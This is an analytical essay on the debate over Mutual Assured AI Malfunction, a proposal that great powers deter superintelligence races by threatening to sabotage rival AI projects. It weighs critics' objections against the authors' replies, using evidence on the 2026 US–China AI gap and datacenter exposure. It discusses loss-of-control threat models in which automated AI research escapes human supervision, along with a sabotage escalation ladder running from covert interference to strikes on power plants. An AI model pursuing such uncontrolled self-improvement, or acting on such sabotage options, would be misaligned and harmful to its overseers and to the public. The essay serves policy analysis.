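# How the Authors of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction Answered Their Critics

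## What did the authors propose, who objected, and where did they reply?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a theory of deterrence between states developing advanced artificial intelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. They argued that every great power will threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI strong enough to dominate everyone else, and that this threat, if governments handle it carefully, can discourage all of them from racing.

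Researchers at several policy organisations published objections that spring and summer. Hendrycks replied briefly online, then at length in a September 2025 essay with his colleague Adam Khoja. Some of the terms used in the dispute come from AI research and the rest from nuclear strategy.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence recursion

Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Hendrycks described it as an AI vastly better than all the world's experts at practically everything intellectual, from weapons research to running a business. This is a much more demanding standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which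 usually means something like the ability to do a typical person's intellectual work, though Hendrycks complained that its definition keeps changing. He also warned against imagining that such abilities arrive all at once, and said it would not surprise him if AIs were publishing mathematics papers before a robot could fold his laundry.

The authors worry most about reaching superintelligence through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design the next generation of AIs without human researchers. Research that people run with the help of AI tools does not count.

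Their example is a developer that trains a single AI to do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Software is easy to copy, so the developer makes 10,000 copies and runs them side by side around the clock. Together, the copies put in as many hours of thought in a year as a million human researchers. (Hendrycks guessed in the Lawfare interview that OpenAI had about 200.) The copies design a better AI researcher, the developer copies that one, and the cycle repeats from a higher level.

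A million researchers' worth of labour would produce less than a million researchers' worth of progress, because experiments also need chips, electricity and time. It is hard to say how much these would slow things down, but even a much smaller speed-up would matter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". At a decade per year, a six-month lead would be worth five years of research at today's pace. A small lead might therefore become what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even rivals with nuclear weapons could not resist the state that holds it. Because people would be supervising very little of the work, the developer might also lose control of what it produced.

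### Terms from nuclear strategy

Deterrence means discouraging an act by attaching a penalty to it. David Abecassis, one of the critics, gives the most careful definitions in this debate in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In his account, the deterrer draws a redline, a threshold that the other side must not cross, and threatens to respond if the other side crosses it. The other side has to believe that the deterrer can carry out the threat and is willing to bear the consequences. The penalty must also outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the deterrer must be able to tell when someone has crossed the line.

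Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, a state can send weapons to a threatened ally to make it harder to invade. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave an aggressor worse off even if the act succeeds. Abecassis gives the example of threatening economic sanctions. He notes that those who study deterrence often consider denial more stable, provided it is credible. But denial may not deter a determined opponent unless it makes failure almost certain.

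The best-known example of deterrence by punishment is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Each side keeps enough weapons where a surprise attack can't reach them, such as on submarines, to strike back. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. An attacker might destroy everything it aimed at but would still lose its own cities an hour later, so neither side attacks.

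Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make this arrangement hold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Its own forces will very probably survive, and its counterattack will very probably get through. The weapons are inert until someone launches them, so a state can keep them safely for decades. Finally, both sides understand all of this.

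Under MAD a state may own as many warheads as it likes and the response follows an attack, whereas under MAIM the response comes while the rival is still building, before it has attacked anybody. This sabotage is mostly denial, since the rival loses the project itself. Hendrycks told Lawfare that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that the two differed in many ways. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that MAD is built on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they likened MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

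The critic Michael Mazarr describes the same difference but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM institutionalises the first strike.

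Some of the authors' own language invited the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that introduced the paper to the public in the week of its release, warned that rival projects aiming at superintelligence "will provoke retaliation". In September, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAIM does not depend on retaliation at all. The two statements are compatible if "retaliation" in the op-ed means sabotage in answer to a threatening project, but readers could understandably have taken the word in its nuclear sense.

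The words "preemptive" and "preventive" are also ambiguous. A preemptive attack responds to a threat believed to be imminent, while a preventive attack responds to one expected later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border, and that of prevention is its 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Governments and lawyers excuse preemption far more readily than prevention.

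Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used the phrase "preventive sabotage" in their abstract. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to speak of preemption, and use "preventive war" for an outcome they want to avoid. Mazarr applies "preventive war" to MAIM itself. The choice of term matters because an unfinished AI cannot yet hurt a rival state, so sabotage counts as preemption only if the danger is close once a recursion begins. How close it is is one of the points the two sides dispute.

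### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states have a motive to stop any state's superintelligence project, because a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals also have the means, because the most advanced AI work depends on huge datacenters and poorly guarded secrets, so a capable state can spy on it and disrupt it. In their view, any state that bids for AI dominance must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. When every great power understands this, none makes the attempt, and the result is a standoff somewhat like the nuclear one. Since misjudgement or panic could still turn that standoff into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues say states should make it more stable by stating which projects would provoke them, agreeing on an escalation ladder,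 keeping their AI projects open to disruption, and learning to verify what the others are doing.

The authors call the sabotage a "maiming attack", which covers any action that disables or sets back a rival's AI project. An escalation ladder is a sequence of increasingly severe actions that gives the other side chances to back down. The lowest rungs are spying and covert interference, such as degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Open cyberattacks on datacenters or the power plants that feed them come next, followed by physical attacks. The top rung is broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis observes that this last rung moves from denial to punishment.

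Hendrycks has played down the upper part of the ladder. He told Lawfare that kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with weapons such as missiles and bombs, would be "pretty needless", because a state could instead disable the power plant that serves a datacenter. This explains one of the paper's odder recommendations, that countries should build AI datacenters away from cities. If the same plant also supplies a city, disabling it harms many people who have no part in the project and makes the targeted state angrier. Hendrycks compared the idea to "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, the shift from aiming missiles at populations to aiming them at military bases.

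Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects, that is, protecting them against theft, cyberattack or physical attack, in ways that rivals could take as a drastic escalation. Most governments would respond to a threat of sabotage by hardening their projects, but rivals cannot deter a project they cannot reach. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that he thought securing US labs against a superpower would take many years and make them much less competitive, given how many of their researchers are Chinese nationals. He pointed to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another inspect their territory from the air, as a precedent for gaining stability by giving up some secrecy.

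Verification, the most ambitious of the steadying measures, lets one state check what another is doing with its chips and datacenters, for example through devices that confirm a chip's location or AI-assisted datacenter inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, only spying and the ability to sabotage, and that the more stable forms need verification and enforcement.

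MAIM is one part of a larger plan. The other two are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips outside Taiwan. The authors reject three other strategies and present their plan as an improvement on them.

#### A forecast and a recommendation

Much of the early argument missed the paper's point because the paper makes two claims under one name. It forecasts that great powers will threaten and sabotage each other's superintelligence projects, and it recommends that they accept this condition and work to keep it stable. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim was intended, and decided to test the forecast.

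An unnamed defender, commenting under their article, concedes that the distinction between MAIM as a forecast and MAIM as a recommendation "could have been clearer in the paper". According to the comment, the forecast rests on some "fortunate" facts: AI projects need vast, centralised computing power, and states can already watch and cripple them. The recommendation is that states preserve this mutual vulnerability as the facts change, for instance if AI comes to need fewer chips or governments start putting datacenters underground. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney (2025) also concludes that the paper defended both claims.

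The forecast and the recommendation can be right or wrong independently of each other. If China never dares to strike a US datacenter, the forecast would be wrong, but someone could still hold that the world would be safer if Washington believed in the threat. The forecast would be right if the sabotage does come, but the recommendation would prove disastrous if that sabotage escalates into war. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this distinction in September, when they describe "unstructured preemption" as what happens by default and MAIM's measures as an attempt to make it less dangerous.

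### The objections

Robert Wright, a journalist who writes the Nonzero newsletter, was probably the first to object, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. After recording a long interview with Hendrycks, he realised he had not raised his main doubt, so he put it in the written introduction. He argued that the rules are less clear than under MAD and that each side is likely to misread what the other finds threatening. His example was US limits on chip exports to China, which all three authors support. Wright suspected that Beijing found them far more threatening than Washington realised.

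RAND's critique appeared eight days after the paper. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, checked MAIM against their seven features of MAD and found that it has none of them in the same way. Abecassis objected mainly to the redlines, which he thought were unclear and impossible to monitor. He also doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that if states cannot reliably see how far a rival has got, they may attack a harmless project or miss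 a dangerous one.

These critics disagree with one another. Arnold thinks MAIM could work once its monitoring is repaired. Abecassis accepts that states cannot be expected to stand by, and wants to keep deterrence but draw the redlines much earlier, around chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power. Wildeford and Delaney raise the possibility that the United States should refuse to accept MAIM, harden its datacenters and promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them, though they call this risky and do not endorse it. A reply that satisfies Arnold may therefore not address Wildeford and Delaney's concerns. Delaney notes that the critics from RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and MIRI wrote as individuals, and MIRI attached a notice saying so to its *Refining MAIM*.

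### The replies and who wrote them

The main exchange took a little over six months.

| Date (2025) | What appeared | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, with a post by Hendrycks | Online; LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality |
| 5 March | Interview with Hendrycks, and objection, by Wright | Nonzero |
| 13 March | Critique by Rehman and colleagues | RAND |
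| 20 March | Interview with Hendrycks by Frazier and colleagues | Lawfare |
| 2 April | Critique by Wildeford and Delaney; two comments defending the paper follow | Wildeford's Substack newsletter |
| 11 April | Abecassis's critique, for MIRI | MIRI's website |
| 14 August | Arnold's critique, in AI Frontiers | AI Frontiers |
| 22 September | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja | AI Frontiers |

The two interviews help explain what Hendrycks meant, but they are less useful as replies to critics. When Wright and Hendrycks spoke, Wright had not yet stated his objection. The Lawfare episode came out a week after the RAND critique, but neither Hendrycks nor his interviewer mentions the critique. Hendrycks also made clear in that episode that he was describing a situation that might arise later, once leaders took AI more seriously, and not how Chinese officials thought in March 2025.

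The first direct reply is one of the two comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, almost certainly written by Hendrycks. The commenter responds to their complaint about redlines by naming one, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis quotes an X post by Hendrycks that gives the same example in nearly the same words, and the post and the comment share an identical sentence about a recursion taking months and being open to disruption.

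The other comment is longer, and nobody has established who wrote it. Its writer defends the paper but admits that it blurred forecast and recommendation. The writer also agrees that poor visibility and uncertainty about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD, which Hendrycks and Khoja never say so directly. The writer seems to know the argument well and speaks of "my view", but without a name, these concessions cannot be attributed to Hendrycks, Schmidt or Wang.

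The September essay is therefore the main reply. In it, Hendrycks and Khoja respond by name to particular arguments from Rehman, Wildeford, Delaney, Abecassis and Arnold, but they do not mention Wright. They first argue that a race to superintelligence breeds conflict with or without MAIM, then defend their stabilising measures, and then discuss redlines. In a note on the cross-posted version, Khoja wrote that the essay "perhaps does a better job" than the original paper of arguing for AI deterrence.

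Khoja did not co-write that paper, and Schmidt and Wang did not sign the essay, so only one of the three people who proposed MAIM signed the main reply to its critics. Schmidt and Wang may not agree with the essay where it concedes a point or changes emphasis.

The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief. The Center for AI Safety funds the magazine, and both writers work at the Center. The essay discloses all of this at the end. The magazine had also published Arnold's critique five weeks earlier, which counts in its favour. Still, the writers are interested parties arguing their case in their own magazine, so the essay is not an outside assessment of who won.

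The essay's title calls deterrence "our best option", and its final sentence repeats the phrase. Neither Hendrycks nor Khoja calls it "least bad" there, though much of the essay concerns the dangers of any race to superintelligence, and Hendrycks doesn't use those words in the Lawfare interview either. "Best option" is still a comparative claim, so it could be true even if deterrence is quite likely to fail, as long as every other option is worse.

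## Would states treat a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival?

MAIM can arise by default only if governments want to stop each other's superintelligence projects badly enough to risk a confrontation. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would take that risk because they would fear that a rival would either dominate them or lose control of its AI.

### The argument from superweapons

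One reason to fear domination is that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop weapons its rivals could not match. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leader could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. Under a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. Sensors might locate hidden missile submarines, AIs might track mobile launchers on land, and missile defences might stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

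Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the speed at which new weapons would appear more than any particular weapon. They describe most military disadvantages as "costly but bearable", presumably because the weaker side has time to copy or counter the stronger side's weapons. But a state with a superintelligence might deploy its next weapon before anyone had countered the last one.

The leading state could promise to use its AI peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja think no rival would believe it, just as Russia would not believe such a promise from the United States. Delaney explains that the promise is hard to make credible because international pressure normally holds states to their commitments, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore that pressure. He considers a technical fix, in which the United States would give its AIs a rule not to help overthrow foreign governments and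 to block any successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would also need a way to verify that the rule was in place.

Delaney also points out that a state able to crush a rival might decide that it would lose more than it gained by doing so. That is true, but few governments would stake their survival on a rival's restraint, and a Chinese official would find little reassurance in what American companies have said. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, argues publicly that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and writes of "tools for AI dominance", though a company does not speak for Washington.

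Loss of control is a separate reason to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a state which starts a recursion at full speed will probably lose control of it, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the state's allies would then have grounds for alarm. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. A government willing to take that gamble with its own AI is unlikely to risk war only because a rival is taking it too. Fear of domination must therefore be the main motive between two racing powers, while loss of control gives a stronger motive to states that are not in the race.

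### Can a lead of a few months matter?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In April 2025, they put China about six months behind the United States and thought AI was improving at "a digestible pace". They added that China could probably steal an American model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. They also argued that even a state that fell behind in AI could protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back.

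The unnamed defender who commented under their article accepts part of this. The defender argues that the threat to a state is the gap between its AI and its rival's, and that states would have less reason to sabotage anything if everyone could be confident the gap would stay small. Delaney makes the same point about the gap in a later review. The disagreement is about whether a small gap would stay small. The defender, like Hendrycks and Khoja, answers that a recursion could widen it very quickly.

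Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a modest recursion could speed up research tenfold. At that rate, a leader six months ahead would complete five years' worth of research before its rival reached the same starting point. What happens after that depends on whether the rival can start its own recursion.

| Time since the leader's recursion began | Gap if the rival starts its own after six months | Gap if the rival continues at today's pace |
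|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months of research | 6 months of research |
| 6 months | 5 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | 5 years | 9.5 years |

Five years is a long time in AI. It separates the models of late 2026 from those that existed a year before ChatGPT. But the gap is the lead multiplied by the speed-up, so a threefold speed-up would turn a six-month lead into a gap of only a year and a half, which seems much less likely to lead to world domination.

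The example also shows a weakness in the reply. If the rival does start its own recursion, it reaches every milestone six months after the leader, however fast both move. A better AI might design a missile defence in an afternoon, but somebody still has to build the interceptors and put the sensors in the sea. If that takes two years, the rival will have an equally good AI long before the defence is ready. To turn a short lead into lasting dominance, the leader would have to build its weapons unusually fast or use its AI to stop the rival from catching up. Delaney mentions the second possibility, which would amount to a maiming attack by the leader.

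No one knows whether the tenfold figure is right, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as an illustration without deriving it. Hendrycks and Khoja support the general idea by quoting the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have an interest in making their work sound important. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government cannot base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong, so a rival can be frightened by the prospect of a recursion without being certain that one will happen.

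#### Stolen models and hardened missiles

The defender answers the point about theft by calling theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also list stolen weights as covert sabotage in their example of an escalation ladder. This reply is weak because theft leaves the victim's project running and, as Wildeford and Delaney argued, a government that can count on stealing the result has less reason to disable the project.

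Delaney himself raises a better reply, which is that a thief also needs chips. If the leader ran 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, a rival with the same model and a fourteenth of the computing power could run about 700. Stolen models would also go out of date quickly. If AI researchers sped up progress tenfold, a model stolen a month ago would be missing ten months of progress at the normal pace, so the thief would have to keep stealing.

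Delaney argues that nuclear deterrence could survive a rival's superintelligence. He says a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks so that hackers cannot reach them. Even if an attacker sent swarms of tiny drones to jam missile launchers, he concludes, dozens of warheads would probably still get through. Hendrycks and Khoja do not respond to this argument, saying only that a superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether".

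Isolating a network does not hide a submarine, however, and most of the nuclear superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues list work by finding missiles or shooting them down. These weapons would need a great deal of new hardware. They also note that the United States spent heavily on a shield against nuclear missiles during the Cold War and failed to build one. An early superintelligence might do better, but a rival with a large nuclear force would probably keep some ability to retaliate for a while. That rival would then face subnuclear dominance, which is a terrible prospect but less obviously worth a war.

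### The gap in 2026

Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of six months has held up well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best public American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks, it matched an American model only four months older.

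Other estimates fall on either side. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month lag, citing a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months as the United States tightens its controls. A tenfold speed-up would turn a lag of four to nine months into a gap of roughly three to seven and a half years.

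Chinese sources describe a smaller gap. DeepSeek's own results implied that its model was about two months behind, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The choice of tests can explain much of this discrepancy. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 95 percent. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. Real differences between leading models hardly show on tests where they all score close to full marks. CAISI is part of the US government and not a neutral judge, but it chose its tests for DeepSeek before seeing the results.

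The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of Horinger, one of China's largest AI datacenters. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and from that estimated that the Huawei chips inside were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX datacenter in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

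One pair of sites is weak evidence about two whole countries, but broader figures also show the US ahead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia's chip output provides roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's, and they think US export controls will probably stop Huawei from catching up. The US think tank Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

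China is far behind the United States in chips but only months behind in models. *Why America Wins*, part of a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, attributes the difference to American companies dividing their country's chips among many projects. By its figures, Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent. China could close some of the gap by concentrating its chips in one national project.

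Part of the answer is that Chinese developers depend on American work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) separates the abilities China could produce on its own from those it gets through smuggled chips, espionage and American models. It emphasizes distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company in the middle of a recursion could keep its newest models to itself, which would prevent outsiders from distilling them. The present lag of a few months may therefore understate how far China would fall behind.

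The evidence from 2026 supports Wildeford and Delaney's claim that no state has had a dominating lead so far. But if a recursion speeds up research as much as Hendrycks and Khoja think, the evidence also strengthens their reply about the gap. A rival short of chips might be unable to start its own recursion, or might run a much slower one, and the last column of the table would then be closer to the truth.

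### Would governments see the threat and act on it?

A government also has to recognise the danger and be willing to respond. Wildeford and Delaney think either condition might not be met. Leaders would need to be very confident that AI was about to decide the balance of power before they risked a war over it, and there is no precedent for this. They would also have to overcome a strong bias towards the status quo, in which training an AI is ordinary business and firing missiles at a datacenter is unthinkable.

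Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies "do not need much excuse" to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military cyber units need just as little to prepare attacks on datacenters, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. They add that many American national security analysts already understand the strategic argument, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert.

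The claim about routine preparation is believable. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) mentions leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. But rehearsing an attack doesn't mean a state has decided to carry it out. Military planners prepare for many wars that their leaders never intend to start, and a cyber unit that has found a way into a datacenter still needs orders from someone who will be thinking about retaliation.

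Hendrycks and colleagues' own historical examples show that a state can recognise a threat and still not attack. They recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. American officials understood the threat and had the means to act while China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, but they held back.

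On the other hand, someone did damage Iran's nuclear facilities with the Stuxnet computer worm, which suggests that governments are more willing to sabotage a project secretly than to attack it openly. Delaney similarly writes that states already treat cyberattacks as more or less normal, whereas missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. Routine preparation therefore makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder more plausible, but it is little evidence about the upper ones. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, unlike any state likely to lead a race to superintelligence.

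#### "Norms will adapt"

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and ask readers to imagine how absurd mutual assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. Once attitudes shift, they say, governments will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own citizens and to other states.

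The comparison is fair but limited, and Delaney uses it too. MAD became an accepted idea after people had seen what nuclear weapons do. The United States destroyed two cities in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries signed the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that treaty as the high point of this learning process. Supporters of MAIM need norms to change before anyone builds a superintelligence, because afterwards would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which leaves diplomacy little time to catch up unless some earlier shock changes minds.

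The reply also weakens the claim in the original paper's abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". If norms still have to adapt before states will act, MAIM was a prediction, and Hendrycks had said much the same to Lawfare.

### What Chinese officials say about American AI

By September 2026, senior Chinese officials were openly describing American AI as a security problem. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article listing six major risks from AI. According to Martin, Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that endangers China's critical infrastructure, though he did not say anyone had used them against China. He also complained about American technology controls and discussed AI's effect on military operations. The next day, China's internet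 regulator issued guidance that treats loss of control as a core risk.

This is good evidence for part of Hendrycks and Khoja's claim. The head of China's main civilian intelligence service follows particular American models and worries about them in public. His analysts have very likely considered what a much stronger model could do.

But in the published accounts, Chen does not argue that a recursion could let one country dominate all the others, which is the argument MAIM depends on. His first concern was that AI threatens "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", chiefly because people hostile to the Communist Party can use it to spread rumours cheaply. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents his article as a call for better regulation so that AI can develop in a healthy and orderly way. National policy has a similar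 emphasis. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) describes the government's "AI Plus" initiative as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, public services and research.

Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China also dismissed American calls to slow AI down. The refusal is hard to interpret, because a government that feared for its survival might have welcomed a slowdown, or might equally have suspected a trick to preserve the American lead.

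Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will ever lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, American progress could take them by surprise. Delaney also suggests that China may not bother with sabotage if it expects to catch up quickly. The figures in China Daily, which put the gap at 3 percent and shrinking, would encourage that expectation.

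Hendrycks and Khoja cite no Chinese analyst or document for their claim that China is equally alert. American awareness may also be patchier than they suggest. In the essay *We're all going to die?*, political scientist Gunitsky (2026) writes that "almost nobody" in his field is asking how a threat to the whole species would change global politics. But intelligence analysts, whose assessments are secret, may have thought about it a great deal.

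China might also have secret plans to sabotage American projects, in which case its public statements would be a poor guide to its intentions. But secret plans don't deter anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". The available statements from 2026 contain no threat of sabotage. They suggest that China could come to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, but not that it is already deterring the United States.

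Focusing on China may also be a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project is in danger if any capable rival finds it intolerable, and Delaney notes that Russia, which cannot compete in AI, may have more reason to attack than China does. A gap of only months between the leaders does not reassure a state that has no hope of catching up.

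## Are AI projects open to sabotage by default, and would they stay so?

Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project, which is half of their claim that "MAIM is the default". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters that are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. They added that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Most important, in their view, a state could not fix these weaknesses soon without falling behind in the AI race.

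Few critics deny that AI projects were easy to damage in 2025. But the critics doubt that damage would stop a project for long, and they expect projects to become harder to damage.

### How exposed are the datacenters?

The largest datacenters are easy to find. Epoch AI has catalogued 99 AI datacenters, using satellite images, building permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. Together they can draw 20.4 gigawatts, including 15.7 for computing equipment and the rest for cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The power figures in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are estimates, some based on cooling equipment as at Horinger. About 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

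It is less clear how concentrated the computing power is. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Sites under 100 megawatts are especially hard to find. The five largest sites account for 28 percent of the catalogued computing power. Texas has 15 of the catalogued sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and a few are as far away as Malaysia.

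A rival would have far fewer sites to attack if it wanted to stop one company rather than a whole country. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can move training to other facilities, and a government could order other companies to lend theirs. To stop one company, a rival might therefore have to contend with the whole country's computing power.

Iran's attacks in 2026 showed that a state would strike datacenters. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars describe how Iran responded to the US and Israeli attack of February by hitting three Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with missiles and drones. Another attack damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai a month later, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets.

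The strikes weaken Wildeford and Delaney's argument that governments consider missile attacks on datacenters unthinkable. But Iran was already at war and the sites were nearby. And the Amazon strikes disrupted banks and payment services, which is very different from halting the development of a new AI. Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese datacenters to stay within national borders, which gives them some protection "from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

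### Security at the companies

Evidence from 2025 supports Hendrycks and Khoja's description of lax security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says security at the leading US labs is "far from where it needs to be" to counter determined attacks by hostile states. It blames Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast, and warns about insiders and about gaps in physical and digital protection.

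Companies could protect their AI projects much better than they do now. RAND researchers have devised a five-level scale for protecting AI models, and a company at the top level could plausibly withstand a priority operation by the most capable states. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue that level. With weaker security, rivals could see more of each other's projects, and cyberattacks would work well enough that nobody felt the need for missiles. But weaker security would also make theft easier.

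AI could make these projects easier or harder to attack. Models that are good at hacking, such as the American ones that worried China's minister of state security, help attackers find flaws in software, but they also help defenders find and repair them. Defenders have the advantage of full access to their own systems. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that a large advance on either side could change how easily China can steal a model.

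The company closest to superintelligence would probably also have the best AI for defending its project, so the project might become harder to penetrate just as rivals grew desperate to stop it. A rival that foresaw this would have a reason to act early, when it had less evidence that the project was dangerous.

### How much would protection cost?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacenter would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source where they give these figures, but readers can compare them with the build times and costs of datacenters above ground.

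Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a datacenter typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, land, cooling and everything else. Going underground should not change the price of the chips, so a one-gigawatt bunker would cost $300 billion only if everything else became about 19 times as expensive, which seems too much. A five-gigawatt site would cost $220 billion even above ground, and doubling its non-hardware costs would bring the total to $290 billion. The paper's $300 billion figure is therefore believable for a bunker of several gigawatts, though that is much larger than any AI datacenter operating today.

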